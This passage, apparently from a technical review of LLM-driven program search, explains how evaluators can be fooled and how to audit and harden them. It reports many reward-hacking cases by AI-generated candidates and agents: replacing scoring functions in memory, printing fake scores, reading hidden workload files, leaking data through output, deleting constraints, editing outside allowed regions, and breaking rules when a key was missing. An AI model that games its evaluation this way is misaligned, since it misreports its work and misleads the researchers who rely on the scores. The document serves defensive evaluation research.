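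These predictions only determine which candidates get a slow evaluation. A candidate can't become a parent until the slow evaluator has accepted it, so a bad prediction wastes one evaluation but doesn't contaminate later generations. The system also regularly sends some unranked candidates straight to the slow evaluator, in case all the fast evaluators make the same mistake.

The researchers compared Janus with an otherwise similar search that had no low-compute evaluators. The table shows how many compute-intensive evaluations each search needed to reach 99% of the simpler search's final improvement.

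| Task | Without cheap evaluators | With Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Charging batteries quickly | 82 | 32 |
| Managing network queues | 222 | 100 |
| Separating light by wavelength | 48 | 40 |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Delivering perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average reduction was 59%, with three runs per method on each task. Without updates to the evaluators, the final improvement fell from 6.0% to 5.2% on network queues and from 656% to 430% on separating light. The results show that a lightweight model can save many runs of a computationally demanding simulator. They don't show whether the winning designs would work on a real battery or network, because the designs were tested only in simulation.

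Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues propose a system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, that changes evaluators only at checkpoints, so all candidates between two checkpoints face the same test. A new evaluator can replace the current one only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers. The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, so a lucky result on a few examples isn't enough.

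When the system replaces its evaluator, it erases every score the old one gave. In a test where the researchers kept the old scores, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking. To limit rescoring, the system keeps doubling the gap between the checkpoints at which it can replace the evaluator. In a search with 1,000 evaluations, replacing the evaluator after every evaluation would require up to about 500,000 rescorings. Replacing it only after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 evaluations would require at most 1,023.

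Iacob and colleagues tested the system on coding, writing papers and writing proofs, but not on computer-systems performance. The largest gains were in writing papers, where a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from one evolved writer, compared with 21.8% for a writer evolved with a fixed evaluator. But AI reviewers are a doubtful standard, because one reviewer accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones, and the researchers had to train a new reviewer to correct this.

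A learned evaluator needs regular comparison with results it didn't produce to keep it from drifting. In Janus those results come from the slower evaluator, and in the Cambridge system from the fixed examples. But candidates late in a search may look nothing like the fixed examples, so an evaluator could stay accurate on the examples while misjudging every current candidate, much as the protein model did. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that the fixed set ties the evaluation to whatever it can already measure. A performance search could keep a fixed set to prevent gradual decline and also add new measurements of recent candidates.

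Agreement between evaluators is a weaker safeguard. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write many scoring functions and gave more weight to those whose rankings agreed with the others. This reduces the influence of a single outlier, but they point out that a majority of similar functions can become an "echo chamber" and agree strongly on a wrong ranking. They added another AI agent to review the weights, but that agent could make the same mistake.

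### Measuring the wrong thing

Even a perfect simulator doesn't help if the score rewards the wrong result. For example, a score for cleaning up noisy signals may penalise every oscillation, including those in the true signal.

Penalising every change of direction in a filter's output can favour outputs that are too smooth. For example, the score might be the output's correlation with the true signal, minus 0.05 for each change of direction. If the true signal has six changes of direction, an output that matches it exactly scores 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. A smoother output with a correlation of 0.90 and two changes of direction scores 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, so the search will select it. If the score penalises only changes of direction beyond the true signal's six, the exact match scores 1 and the smoother output scores 0.90.

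In their cosmology work, Li and colleagues first scored each reconstruction by its average correlation with the true early universe, giving every scale equal weight. The search found algorithms that did slightly better on small scales but much worse on large ones. These algorithms were scientifically useless because the sound-wave pattern that cosmologists want to measure is mostly on large scales.

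An average can easily reward such a trade. Suppose ten of 50 measured scales are large. If the correlation on those ten falls from 0.95 to 0.75, the average drops by 0.04. A gain of 0.06 on each of the other 40 scales raises it by 0.048, so the score still goes up. Li and colleagues added a penalty for any algorithm whose large-scale correlation fell below an acceptable minimum, and they report that this stopped the problem. They could do this because they knew which scales mattered most. The penalty wouldn't protect any other quality that the score leaves out.

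The wireless study also used an average. Aït Aoudia and colleagues divided each equalizer's error rate by that of a standard program at two signal strengths and averaged the two ratios, counting anything below 1 as an improvement. A program with a tenth of the standard error rate at one strength and 1.8 times the standard rate at the other would count as an improvement, with a score of 0.95. The researchers also plotted the chosen equalizer's error rate over a range of signal strengths, which is a good way to spot such a trade-off.

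A score can also be accurate but a poor guide because most candidates can already max it out. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored 3-SAT solvers only by how many problems with 320 variables they solved. The starting solver could already solve most problems with 453 variables, so the score left little room to reward anything better. After 62 new designs, the search still hadn't found a solver that could handle larger problems. When they used an expert's formula that predicted how much work it would take to solve problems with 2,000 variables, one run reached 2,560 variables but another reached only 640. With a changing combination of scoring functions, one run reached 1,280 and an earlier one reached 1,810. With so few runs, it isn't clear whether the combination is better than the expert's formula.

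### Confirmation in real use

Deployment tests all of these choices together. The clearest example is AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, so any idle processor capacity is stranded. The rule gives each machine a priority based on the job's processor and memory needs and the machine's free capacity. It ranks only machines that the scheduler has already found can run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't make an invalid assignment.

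Novikov and colleagues describe how Google checked the winning rule. The search used a simulator that replayed past snapshots of demand. The researchers then tested the rule on recent workloads not used in the search, and it beat the existing rule. Google installed it across all its data centres, and later measurements agreed with the simulator. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement behind the 0.7% saving, but that measurement is much stronger evidence than a simulated gain alone.

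None of the ten ADRS case studies in the December 2025 paper reports a test in production. The Berkeley group later timed a query-rewriting policy on a real database, which is closer to production, but the queries came from a standard benchmark. The ADRS gains were therefore measured on particular simulators, recordings and benchmarks, and how much of them would remain in production is unknown.

A smaller organisation could find out by running the old and new rules side by side on randomly chosen groups of machines, though small gains take a long time to confirm. Suppose the share of wasted capacity in a group has a day-to-day standard deviation of five percentage points, and each day's result is independent. A gain of 0.7 points would then reach two standard errors only after about 400 days of data for each rule, which would take 20 days to collect with 20 groups of machines per rule. A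 gain of seven points would need only about four days of data per rule.

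## Keeping candidate programs away from the scoring code

A correct scoring formula can still produce a false score if the candidate can change the numbers that go into it. Many evaluators are short Python scripts that load the candidate's code and call it directly. The candidate and the evaluator then run in the same process and share memory, so Python lets the candidate replace functions that the evaluator uses. A candidate can also gain an unfair advantage by reading the evaluator's files, or by passing information to later candidates in its printed output. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found all of these weaknesses in existing evaluators that they adapted for AgentDiscover.

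### Scoring in a separate process

On the signal-cleaning task, part of the score is the correlation between the filter's output and the true signal, which can't exceed 1. One candidate replaced the correlation function with one that always returned a billion, and the evaluator gave it a score of 200 million, on a task where even the true signal scores below 1. The evaluator's arithmetic was correct (the figures suggest that correlation has a weight of 0.2), but it used the candidate's made-up correlation. Another candidate printed a score in the evaluator's format and exited, and the evaluator reported that score.

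Anyone would notice a score of 200 million. A replacement function that returned 0.95 would be much harder to spot.

The fix is to run the candidate in its own process, take only its proposed solution, and calculate the score in a process that has never loaded the candidate's code. The candidate can still replace the correlation function in its own process, but the evaluator uses its own copy.

The format of a solution can also expose the scoring code to the candidate program. On LLM-SQL, candidates returned the reordered table as a pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle can contain instructions that run when another program opens it, so a candidate's code could run inside the scoring process. Farahbakhsh and colleagues therefore accept only the expected types of data. A plain format such as JSON avoids the problem because it holds only numbers, text and simple structures like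 lists.

Users of Google's commercial AlphaEvolve must arrange this separation themselves, because the service sends out candidates and receives scores but never runs the evaluator. When a simple formula produces the score, Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* suggests running the evaluation in the same process as the controller, the user's program that communicates with AlphaEvolve. This saves effort, but a candidate running in that process could change its own score before the controller sends it. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* describes a safer option, running candidates in an isolated test environment.

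*CORAL* keeps its scoring code in a private folder that its agents can't read or change. This protects the file, but if an evaluator loads a candidate program into its own process, the candidate can still change the scoring functions in memory.

Running candidates in a separate process makes short running times harder to measure. If the process takes 50 milliseconds to start and a kernel runs for one, a clock outside the process will mostly measure the start-up. So the timer often has to run in the same process as the kernel, where a candidate could tamper with it. An outside clock can still help check the timer. If the timer reports one second for 10,000 runs and the outside clock shows 11 seconds, either the timer is wrong or the program is doing a lot of work outside the timed section.

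### Private data and printed output

In expert placement, a candidate should have access only to the recent loads, and the evaluator scores its placement on the next recorded load. A candidate that can read the next load doesn't have to predict it.

AgentDiscover's coding agent couldn't open the file of recorded loads from its workspace, but the programs it submitted ran where they could open it. Candidates that read the file raised the balance score from 0.25 to 0.44. Farahbakhsh and colleagues tried blocking programs that contained certain keywords, but this failed because a program can assemble a file's location from harmless-looking pieces.

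Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends a more careful version of this check, which analyses the structure of the code and rejects programs that use any of seven names, including `eval` and `setattr`. The list leaves out `open`, Python's ordinary function for opening files, and a program can replace a function without using any of the seven names. A longer list would catch more exploits but also reject more harmless programs. The check takes little effort and may be worth having, but the reliable fix is to keep the private file out of reach. Farahbakhsh and colleagues replaced the file with an empty folder wherever candidates run.

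The agent also found a way to learn the loads without opening the file. Every evaluation used the same loads in the same order, and the evaluator's feedback to the agent included whatever a candidate printed. Candidates printed the loads, and later candidates contained precomputed answers for them. In the strongest run, this raised the score from 0.153, the best result without cheating, to 0.201, a 31% gain that could easily pass for a real discovery. These figures are probably lower than the earlier ones because they measure the whole score, and balance is only one part of it.

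The researchers corrected this by withholding printed output from the search. They also withheld error messages, because a candidate program can put any text in them.

### Which code the model may change

Some candidates remove a constraint from their own code. In Prism, the Berkeley group's model-placement task, a program assigns language models to GPUs with limited memory. The memory limit was a variable in the file that the AI was rewriting, and one candidate deleted it. Any line that used the variable then caused an error, but the program caught the error and continued, so the limit no longer applied.

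Cheng and colleagues report that reward hacking was more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only small edits, though they give no counts. They recommend starting with small edits inside a marked region and keeping constraints outside it. If the search later needs more varied programs, they suggest removing any code that doesn't need to change and then allowing full rewrites.

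The markers help only if the search software enforces them. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to search for rules that decide which stored data a language model can discard while reading a long text. In one run of 1,500 steps, the markers were supposed to let the model writing the programs change only the formula that ranks the data by importance. By step 1,073, the search had found a legitimate rule that scored 90.7 on a test of long-text tasks. At step 1,264, a program took the lead with 95.6, the score a language model gets when it discards nothing. The model writing the programs had changed the selection function, which was outside the marked region, so that it kept everything.

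OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention the markers, and in version 0.5.1 the code that applied the edits didn't check them. Poudel and colleagues propose rejecting any edit outside the markers, which takes about ten lines of code, and stating the rule in the prompt. They also want the evaluator to check how much data the program keeps, which would have caught this exploit wherever the edit was made.

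Restricting edits can also rule out good programs. A better method may need to use a different data structure or combine two steps that the original program keeps separate, and the model can't make such changes if the relevant code is outside the markers. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but don't measure it.

A small region doesn't always prevent large changes, though. When Poudel and colleagues narrowed the region to the ranking formula and listed the available signals in it, the best result of a 500-step search rose from 73.4 to 90.1. The list probably accounts for most of the gain, and this was a single run. Still, the search found a kind of rule that none of their earlier searches from the same starting signals had.

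A search can also limit where the model makes changes without limiting their size. Lange and colleagues let ShinkaEvolve's model rewrite the entire marked region, but if anything outside it changes, the model has to try again. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a search for faster programs to train a language model, in which the search model may change any part of the code. When a program runs, the evaluator replaces important settings with its own, including the training data, the test data and the formula for measuring errors. The best evolved program finished training in 172.7 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the existing record. Overriding settings protects only the ones that the evaluator's author thought to include.

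Markers limit only which code the model can edit. When the program runs, code inside the marked region can still replace functions outside it, so scoring needs its own process. If that process keeps its own copy of the memory limit and checks every placement against it, deleting the limit from the candidate's file won't improve the score. With this setup, a team can give the model much more freedom to edit the program. Restricting edits is still useful when the evaluator can't fully check the output, or when the surrounding code has to stay unchanged because the team will use it with the winning program.

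### A design to copy

The design below combines AgentDiscover's corrections with a limit on edits. It uses expert placement as the example because that task includes data that needs to be hidden.

1. Before the search starts, store the evaluator and the recorded loads where neither the coding agent nor the candidates can read them. Keep them out of the workspace's version history too.
2. For each candidate, paste the marked region into a clean copy of the surrounding code. Run the result in a new container, an isolated environment with its own files, with no network access and with limits on time and memory.
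3. Send the candidate only the loads that it would know in real use, as JSON.
4. Accept only a placement in return, as a list giving the number of the expert in each slot. Reject a list of the wrong length or with anything in it but valid expert numbers.
5. In a separate process that never loads the candidate's code, check that every expert has a copy and that the placement respects all the limits. Then score it on the next load. Only after that, send this load to the candidate and ask for its next placement.
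6. Return the overall score to the search. If the placement was invalid, also return one of a fixed set of messages, such as "expert missing". Save anything the candidate printed in a log that only the researchers can read.
7. Delete the container, so that the candidate can't leave files for later ones.

If a candidate runs out of time, the evaluator should stop it, record a failure and move on. *CORAL* does this after 300 seconds unless the user chooses another limit.

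It helps to ask for the smallest answer that fully describes the solution. On LLM-SQL, for example, a candidate could return the reordered row numbers and the order of the fields in each row, and the evaluator could build the table itself. The candidate then couldn't invent or alter a row, and the evaluator could detect repeated rows by checking for repeated numbers.

### How much feedback to return

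Withholding output makes the search safer but also makes failed programs harder to repair. AgentDiscover avoids much of this problem by letting the agent test programs in its own workspace, where it has only public files but can see all the output. After a formal submission, the agent receives little more than the score, the distance to the target and a count of its attempts. A search loop without a coding agent could run every candidate twice, first on public examples with full error messages, then on the private workloads with only the score returned. The model would still get no explanation for a crash that happens only on private data, so the public examples should include as many unusual cases as possible.

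A candidate program's score can leak much less about the private workloads than its printed output can. A three-digit score has 1,000 possible values, so it carries about ten bits, while a 1,000-character message can carry about 8,000. Over 100 candidates, the scores reveal at most about 1,000 bits about the workloads, while a few long messages could reveal a whole workload. Returning a separate score for each of 50 workloads raises the limit from ten bits per candidate to 500, which is one reason very detailed feedback can encourage overfitting.

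AlphaEvolve's cloud service accepts short comments, called insights, along with each score. Google Cloud recommends no more than ten per candidate and advises users to shorten raw error logs, mainly to avoid triggering its safety filters. Shortening a log reduces leakage, but a single line can still hold a few numbers from a private workload. A comment generated by the evaluator, such as the number of tests passed, is much safer than text from the candidate.

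Changing the workloads during the search would also make memorised answers useless, as long as the evaluator still compares each child program with its parent on the same workloads.

### What isolation can't fix

Isolation ensures that the evaluator's own code calculates the score, but that code can be wrong. Even a perfectly isolated evaluator could accept LLM-SQL's repeated row, or give an overly smooth signal a better score than the true one.

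A missing check also misled earlier searches by Poudel and colleagues, in which the model could edit the selection step. Two of the winning programs were supposed to discard 88% of the language model's data, but they lacked the code that cuts the ranked list to the required length, so they discarded nothing. The evaluator did not count what they kept, and both scored 95.6, close to the 95.7 that the language model scores with all its data. When the researchers restored the missing code, the scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0, both below the 70.6 of the best human-designed rule in the comparison.

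A candidate can also put false information in the solution it returns. On Cloudcast, Oved and colleagues found plans that delivered all the data but appeared to cost a fraction of their true price. The evaluator had calculated the cost from the network details in the plan instead of those in the task. Running such a program again in a clean container gives the same false cost, because the false details are part of its output. When the researchers removed one of these plans from the top of EvoX's results, EvoX's lead over plain sampling fell from 8% to 5%. To prevent this, the evaluator should accept only the routes from the candidate and look up the price of every connection in its own copy of the network.

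## Auditing the winning program and repairing the evaluator

An isolated evaluator with a careful validity check can still contain an unnoticed mistake, and the top-scoring program is the most likely to have benefited from it. A team can spend a day or two studying the winner closely, which would be impossible for thousands of candidates.

### Six steps for judging a surprising result

The quickest test is to compare the score with a known bound. For 26 circles packed in a unit square, the total area, or the sum of πr², is at most 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of the radii is at most √(26/π), or about 2.877. Any score clearly above that is false. For kernels, the hardware limits that Lin and colleagues use serve as the bound. But this test catches only impossible scores, so a false score of 2.64 would pass as a new record.

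Next, someone should read the program. Reading catches skipped work, hard-coded answers and false reports. In *Vulcan*, reading showed that all fifty evolved caching rules under-reported their memory use. It can also expose assumptions that suit only the test workloads. In *AIChilles*, reading revealed that a 66-line evolved rule for placing models on GPUs gave priority to large models, although the objective gives no reason to favour them. Reading is a poor way to detect timing noise or a lenient tolerance, and it gets harder as programs grow. Another evolved rule for the same task had 456 lines, compared with 45 in the human version.

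The third step is to score the program with a second evaluator, which someone writes from the problem statement without looking at the first one's code. This catches both bugs in the original evaluator and programs that tamper with it. *SafeDSE* (2026), which presents a tool for designing safety-critical systems, reports that disagreements between two independent computations revealed defects, and that some of the corrections changed results in the first draft. A second evaluator misses any constraint that both writers forget.

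A direct check of the output can be very simple. Oved and colleagues checked how much of the task each run's best program completed. On the model placement task, 22 of the 120 winning programs failed this check, and some served only 2% of requests. None failed on the two mathematical tasks, whose evaluators already check the output.

The fourth step is a held-out test, which catches overfitting and lucky measurements but misses exploits that work on every workload. *AIChilles* makes this test stricter by searching for valid workloads on which an evolved program does worse than the human program it replaced. Across 30 evolved programs for five of the Berkeley tasks, it found 49 weaknesses. In 25 cases the evolved program was much slower, in 11 it used much more memory, in seven it failed, and in six it gave a worse solution. For example, one expert-placement program fills slots in batches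 of up to 20 and crashes when there are only eight experts, because it tries to access a ninth.

The researchers then ran this test on every candidate during a search and gave any program with a weakness a score of −100. Warning the model about such weaknesses in the prompt had not prevented them. The gain over the human program fell from 19% to zero on model placement and from 49% to 3.9% on transaction scheduling, but rose from 12% to 21% on expert placement. The lost gains weren't necessarily false. A slower scheduler can be worth using if it saves more time than it adds, but here it gets the same score as one that crashes.

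Fifth, removing parts of the program one at a time shows where the gain comes from. Suppose a 300-line scheduler saves 12%. It still saves 11% without its elaborate sorting step, but only 2% without its final round of swaps. Most of the gain then comes from the swaps, and the sorting can probably be removed. This test can correct a wrong explanation of why the program works, but it doesn't catch evaluator bugs, because the same evaluator scores every reduced version. It can also mislead when two parts do the same job, since removing either one alone changes little.

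A literature search comes last because it can show only whether a method is new, not whether it works. Language models learn from published papers and code, so a winning program may be an old method with new variable names. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices uses 48 multiplications, but Abraham Waksman published one in 1970 that needs only 46. Waksman's method requires entries that give the same product in either order, as ordinary numbers do, so unlike AlphaEvolve's, it can't be applied recursively to blocks of a larger matrix. The older method therefore narrows the claim but doesn't refute it. A literature search will miss private code, and it will often miss methods that another field knows by a different name.

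### A second agent that reviews every candidate

Some systems automate the reading of code during the search. In Vesper, built by Ishibashi and colleagues, a coding agent writes each candidate and the evaluator scores it. A second agent then inspects the code to decide whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring, and programs flagged as exploits can't become parents of later candidates.

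The researchers tested Vesper on packing 26 circles, with 40 million tokens per run and two runs per setting. Two OpenAI models wrote programs, and the less capable one, gpt-5.1-codex-mini, did all the reviewing. In half the settings, the agent writing the programs could consult a database of past attempts.

| Model writing the programs | Database | Programs flagged | Best score with review | Best valid score without review |
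|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Without review, the stronger model's highest recorded score exceeded ten billion. Ishibashi and colleagues later removed every score above 3, which left the valid scores in the last column. They write that review improved the stronger model's results, but their table shows no improvement in any setting. Review also uses tokens, so the stronger model could generate only about three-quarters as many programs. On this problem, a one-line cutoff based on the known bound would have worked as well. Review makes more sense where nobody knows a bound, or where false scores look believable.

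The unreviewed runs still found excellent packings, which also casts some doubt on the warning that one inflated score can ruin a search. The false scores may have appeared late or stayed on a few of Vesper's five islands.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hack more. The difference between these two models is too large to be luck. The weaker model wrote about 376 programs in the reviewed runs, and at the stronger model's lower rate, about 29 would have been hacks. But this is one pair of models on one problem. The agents also worked in a repository that contained the evaluation code, so better isolation might have prevented many of the hacks. Hacking can also become rarer as agents improve. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, the hacking rate on kernel tasks fell from 55% to 39% and then to 32% as the agents rewrote the code around their model.

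### HackDetector and the limits of a single reviewer

A larger test of automated review comes from GSO (General Software Optimization), a benchmark in which models try to speed up real software libraries. A patch succeeds if the library still passes its tests and gets at least 95% of the speedup an expert achieved. GSO also has an added reviewer called HackDetector, which gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a list of criteria, asks several times whether the model's patch games the benchmark, and takes a majority vote.

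HackDetector flagged about 30% of attempts as hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts, and those that also met the speed requirement made up 1–5%. OpenAI's o3 fell from second to sixth place on the leaderboard after the adjustment. In one flagged patch, the model's code had to detect whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, but it checked only the first, middle and last numbers. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes this check, so the program returns row 3 instead of row 7. A careless programmer could have written the same code, and the developers admit that it is often unclear what counts as reward hacking. Whether the patch is a hack or a mistake, an auditor has to reject it and add a test that catches it.

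The developers tuned HackDetector by checking hundreds of its detections by hand. This can expose false alarms but not the hacks that HackDetector missed. Having GPT-5 vote several times reduces random mistakes, but it doesn't help if GPT-5 consistently misjudges a certain trick.

Combining different kinds of detector works better than using one alone. *PerfAgent* (2026) compares HackDetector, GSO's reviewer, with a rule-based detector from a similar benchmark, SWE-fficiency. The rule adds protection by looking for programs that inspect which code is calling them so that they can behave differently during timing and correctness tests. On its own, it missed the most common hack, storing answers inside the timing loop, which HackDetector is better at catching.

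### False alarms and shared blind spots

*RH-Detect* (2026) measured how often language models wrongly flag honest work. The false-alarm rate was 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 3.5% for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. At these rates, in a search with 312 honest programs, Gemini would wrongly reject about seven and GPT-5 Nano about 110. Honest programs that break records may be flagged more often, because their code is likely to look unusual.

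Vesper's reviewer flagged none of the weaker model's roughly 376 programs. If none of them was a hack, the reviewer's false-alarm rate on such programs is probably below 1%. But the same model wrote and reviewed the programs, so it might have missed its own hacks. This is somewhat less likely because the weaker model's top scores in the unreviewed runs were all believable, even without a cutoff.

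A model that overlooks a constraint while writing a program may well overlook it again while reviewing. Zhao and colleagues asked the writing model to review its own search and got erratic results. *Omokage* (2026), a study of how agents write GPU programs, does not use language models in scoring. A separate model looks for bugs beyond the tested inputs, and a model other than the one under study checks each agent's record for hacking.

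Using a different model helps, but it doesn't make the errors independent. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Models trained on much the same text probably also share failures.

A search can also favor programs that fool its reviewer. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes training an agent on rewards that depended partly on a language-model judge. The agent filled its answers with increasingly complex code, and the judge wrongly accepted them. Adding a style check fixed the problem. Using a reviewer to decide which programs survive a search creates similar pressure, so the final audit should use a reviewer that was not used in the search.

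Giving a reviewer programs with planted hacks can show how many hacks the reviewer misses. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) sought such hacks to test its auditing agent, but leading models almost always refused direct requests to cheat. The paper then gave an agent a task without the access key it needed, and the agent broke the rules in seven of eight runs. A test should also include unusual but honest programs, to measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

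### Attacking the evaluator before the search

A team can look for flaws in an evaluator before the search starts by having a model try to cheat it. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to pass the evaluators of 1,968 command-line tasks without doing the work. The models couldn't see the evaluators' code, but they cheated successfully on 323 tasks (16%). A language model decided which passing attempts were cheating, and a manual check of the first 49 affected tasks found no false alarms. A follow-up paper reports the same number of successful cheating attempts but counts 409 affected tasks out of 1,860 (22%), so the exact share is uncertain.

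Zhong and colleagues' hacker-fixer loop repairs such evaluators with three agents. The hacker looks for an exploit, the fixer changes the evaluator to block it, and the solver attempts the task honestly. The loop keeps the change only if the solver still passes. The hacker then attacks the new version. Gemini 3 Flash was the hacker and fixer, and stronger models tested the repaired evaluators.

On a KernelBench matrix-multiplication task, repairing the evaluator cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate with published exploits from 62% to zero. Without hints, the success rate fell from 76% to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to zero for Claude Opus 4.7.

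But the repaired evaluator also rejected every honest kernel. To save time, the researchers had tested the repairs on the task's reference program instead of on kernels written by a solver. The reference program doesn't call the standard PyTorch function for loading custom GPU code, so it still passed when the fixer blocked that function along with the exploits. After the researchers showed the fixer an honest kernel that had failed, it relaxed two checks. The evaluator then passed 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Opus's, about the same as before any repairs, and the attacks still failed.

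The loop worked less well on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which are much more varied. The success rate of unhinted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 39% to 17%, but that of attacks with published exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. The pass rate for honest attempts also dropped, from 76.1% to 65.2%, even with a real solver in the loop. For example, one new check compared a program's gradients with a reference, so it rejected honest solutions that used regularization, a standard technique that changes the gradients.

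Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) improved the method in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They first moved the evaluator into a separate environment that receives only the agent's output files. Each repaired evaluator then had to pass a review, accept a stored set of honest solutions and let a new solver succeed. The new solver matters because stored solutions don't cover every honest approach. One repaired evaluator accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a new one, which needed a file that was no longer copied into the evaluator's environment.

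The table shows how Claude Opus 5 did against evaluators that weaker models had repaired. Each cell gives the percentage of successful attempts with the original evaluator, after isolation, and after repair.

| Benchmark | Honest attempts | Attacks, evaluator hidden | Attacks, evaluator visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102 tasks) | 93.1 → 94.4 → 91.2 | 69.9 → 30.1 → 12.1 | 99.3 → 96.1 → 63.1 |
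| KernelBench (53 tasks) | 98.7 → 100 → 98.1 | 93.1 → 3.1 → 0 | 98.1 → 92.5 → 81.1 |
| SETA (155 generated command-line tasks) | 95.3 → 96.3 → 90.3 | 90.1 → 62.8 → 35.1 | 98.9 → 95.1 → 74.2 |

Isolation did much of the work against attackers who couldn't see the evaluator, but almost none against those who could. Repair helped in both cases, yet an attacker who could read the repaired evaluator still usually won. On Terminal Bench, Opus 5 found an exploit for 72% of tasks within three attempts. A search makes hundreds of attempts at one task and gets a score after each, so even a repaired evaluator should stay hidden. (In a search, though, most candidates come from a model trying to solve the problem, whereas these attackers had instructions to cheat.)

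Dropping the three tests on repairs cut Opus 5's honest success rate on Terminal Bench from 91.2% to 71.2%, while attacks with the evaluator visible fell only from 63.1% to 57.5%. Losing that many honest solutions for so small a drop in attacks would be bad for algorithm discovery, where the best program may look nothing like the reference. The stored set of honest solutions should therefore include some unusual ones. Model fees for the full procedure averaged about $1.45 per Terminal Bench task and $4.42 per KernelBench task, less than a typical search costs.

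The loop can block only exploits that its hacker finds. Zhong and colleagues argue that a hacker from the same generation of models as the agent it defends against will probably find the same exploits as that agent. Similarity to the agent is therefore useful in a hacker, although it is a weakness in a reviewer.

### Repairing the archive after a flaw

If a flaw turns up during or after a search, correcting the evaluator isn't enough, because the archive still contains the old scores. Suppose the company with the nightly jobs is running a larger search on a recorded night of 50 jobs, and someone notices that the evaluator only counts the assignments. The archive holds ten programs, each scored by the number of minutes until the last job ends.

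| Program | Parent | Old score | Result with the corrected check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 200 | Valid, 200 | Keep |
| 2 | 1 | 190 | Valid, 190 | Keep |
| 3 | 1 | 194 | Valid, 194 | Keep |
| 4 | 2 | 185 | Valid, 185 | Keep |
| 5 | 2 | 120 | Jobs missing | Discard |
| 6 | 5 | 112 | Jobs missing | Discard |
| 7 | 5 | 118 | Jobs missing | Discard |
| 8 | 6 | 176 | Valid, 176 | Discard after reading |
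| 9 | 4 | 178 | Valid, 178 | Keep |
| 10 | 7 | 116 | Jobs missing | Discard |

The company has to rescore every program. If it deleted only the winner, program 6, then program 10 would take the lead, followed by programs 7 and 5, all with the same flaw.

Program 8 passes the corrected check and has the best valid score, but it descends from program 6. The company reads it and finds that it still repeats short jobs whenever a night has more than 50, a condition the recorded night doesn't meet. The safest default is to discard every descendant of a false accept and restore one only after reading it carefully. Farahbakhsh and colleagues store each program with its measurements and links to its parents, so a single database query can find every descendant. The record should also list the programs shown in the prompt as inspirations, because the model can copy a trick from those too.

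The company then reruns its baseline, the existing rule, which had scored 188 minutes. The corrected check shows that when two jobs had the same name, the rule assigned one of them twice and never ran the other. With that fixed, the rule takes 192 minutes. The company would originally have claimed a 40% saving (112 minutes against 188). The corrected saving is 7% (178 against 192), and without rerunning the baseline, the company would have reported 5% (178 against 188). It still needs to test program 9 on other nights. If it resumes the search, it should start from the five remaining programs and add the exploit to the evaluator's tests.

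Published comparisons often skip rerunning baselines. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report an average score of 4,623 on transaction scheduling and compare it with the 4,566 reported in CORAL's own paper. A gap of about 1% means little unless the same evaluator, with a completeness check, has scored both.

A team that only needs the best valid score from a finished search can use a quicker method. Oved and colleagues went through each search's programs in order and re-ran one only if its recorded score would beat the best valid score so far. This took about six re-runs per search instead of 200. It leaves false scores in the archive, so it isn't enough for a search that will continue. It also requires programs that still run, and seven of the Cloudcast winners no longer did.

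Any published claim that relied on an evaluator flaw needs a correction, as Sakana AI's kernel speedups did. Poudel and colleagues caught their evaluator flaws before publication. When one search ended with an exploit, they reported the best legitimate program from earlier in the run. A team that finds a flaw should also tell others who use the same evaluator, since their results may have the same problem.

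### What a paper should disclose

A reader should be able to repeat the audit without asking the researchers for anything. That requires publishing the winning program, the evaluator, the workloads and the exact software versions. If the workloads have to stay private, an outside group can run the audit instead.

The paper should also report:

- How many runs and candidates there were, and how the researchers chose the winner. The best of forty runs needs more scrutiny than the only run.
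- How many runs or programs they discarded, and why. *AlgoEvo* (2026) describes a system that discards any run in which a program bypasses the evaluator, without reporting it. This protects the results, but readers also need the count to judge how often the search cheats.
- Whether the final figure comes from new measurements on held-out workloads, and whether the same evaluator scored the baselines.
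- Who or what reviewed the programs, what share they flagged, and how often they flagged honest ones.
- Every flaw found in the evaluator, with the scores before and after correction.

Corrections should appear beside the numbers they affect. The results table in *Evolution or Illusion?* still prints AdaEvolve's 21,277 in bold, and the explanation is only in the text.
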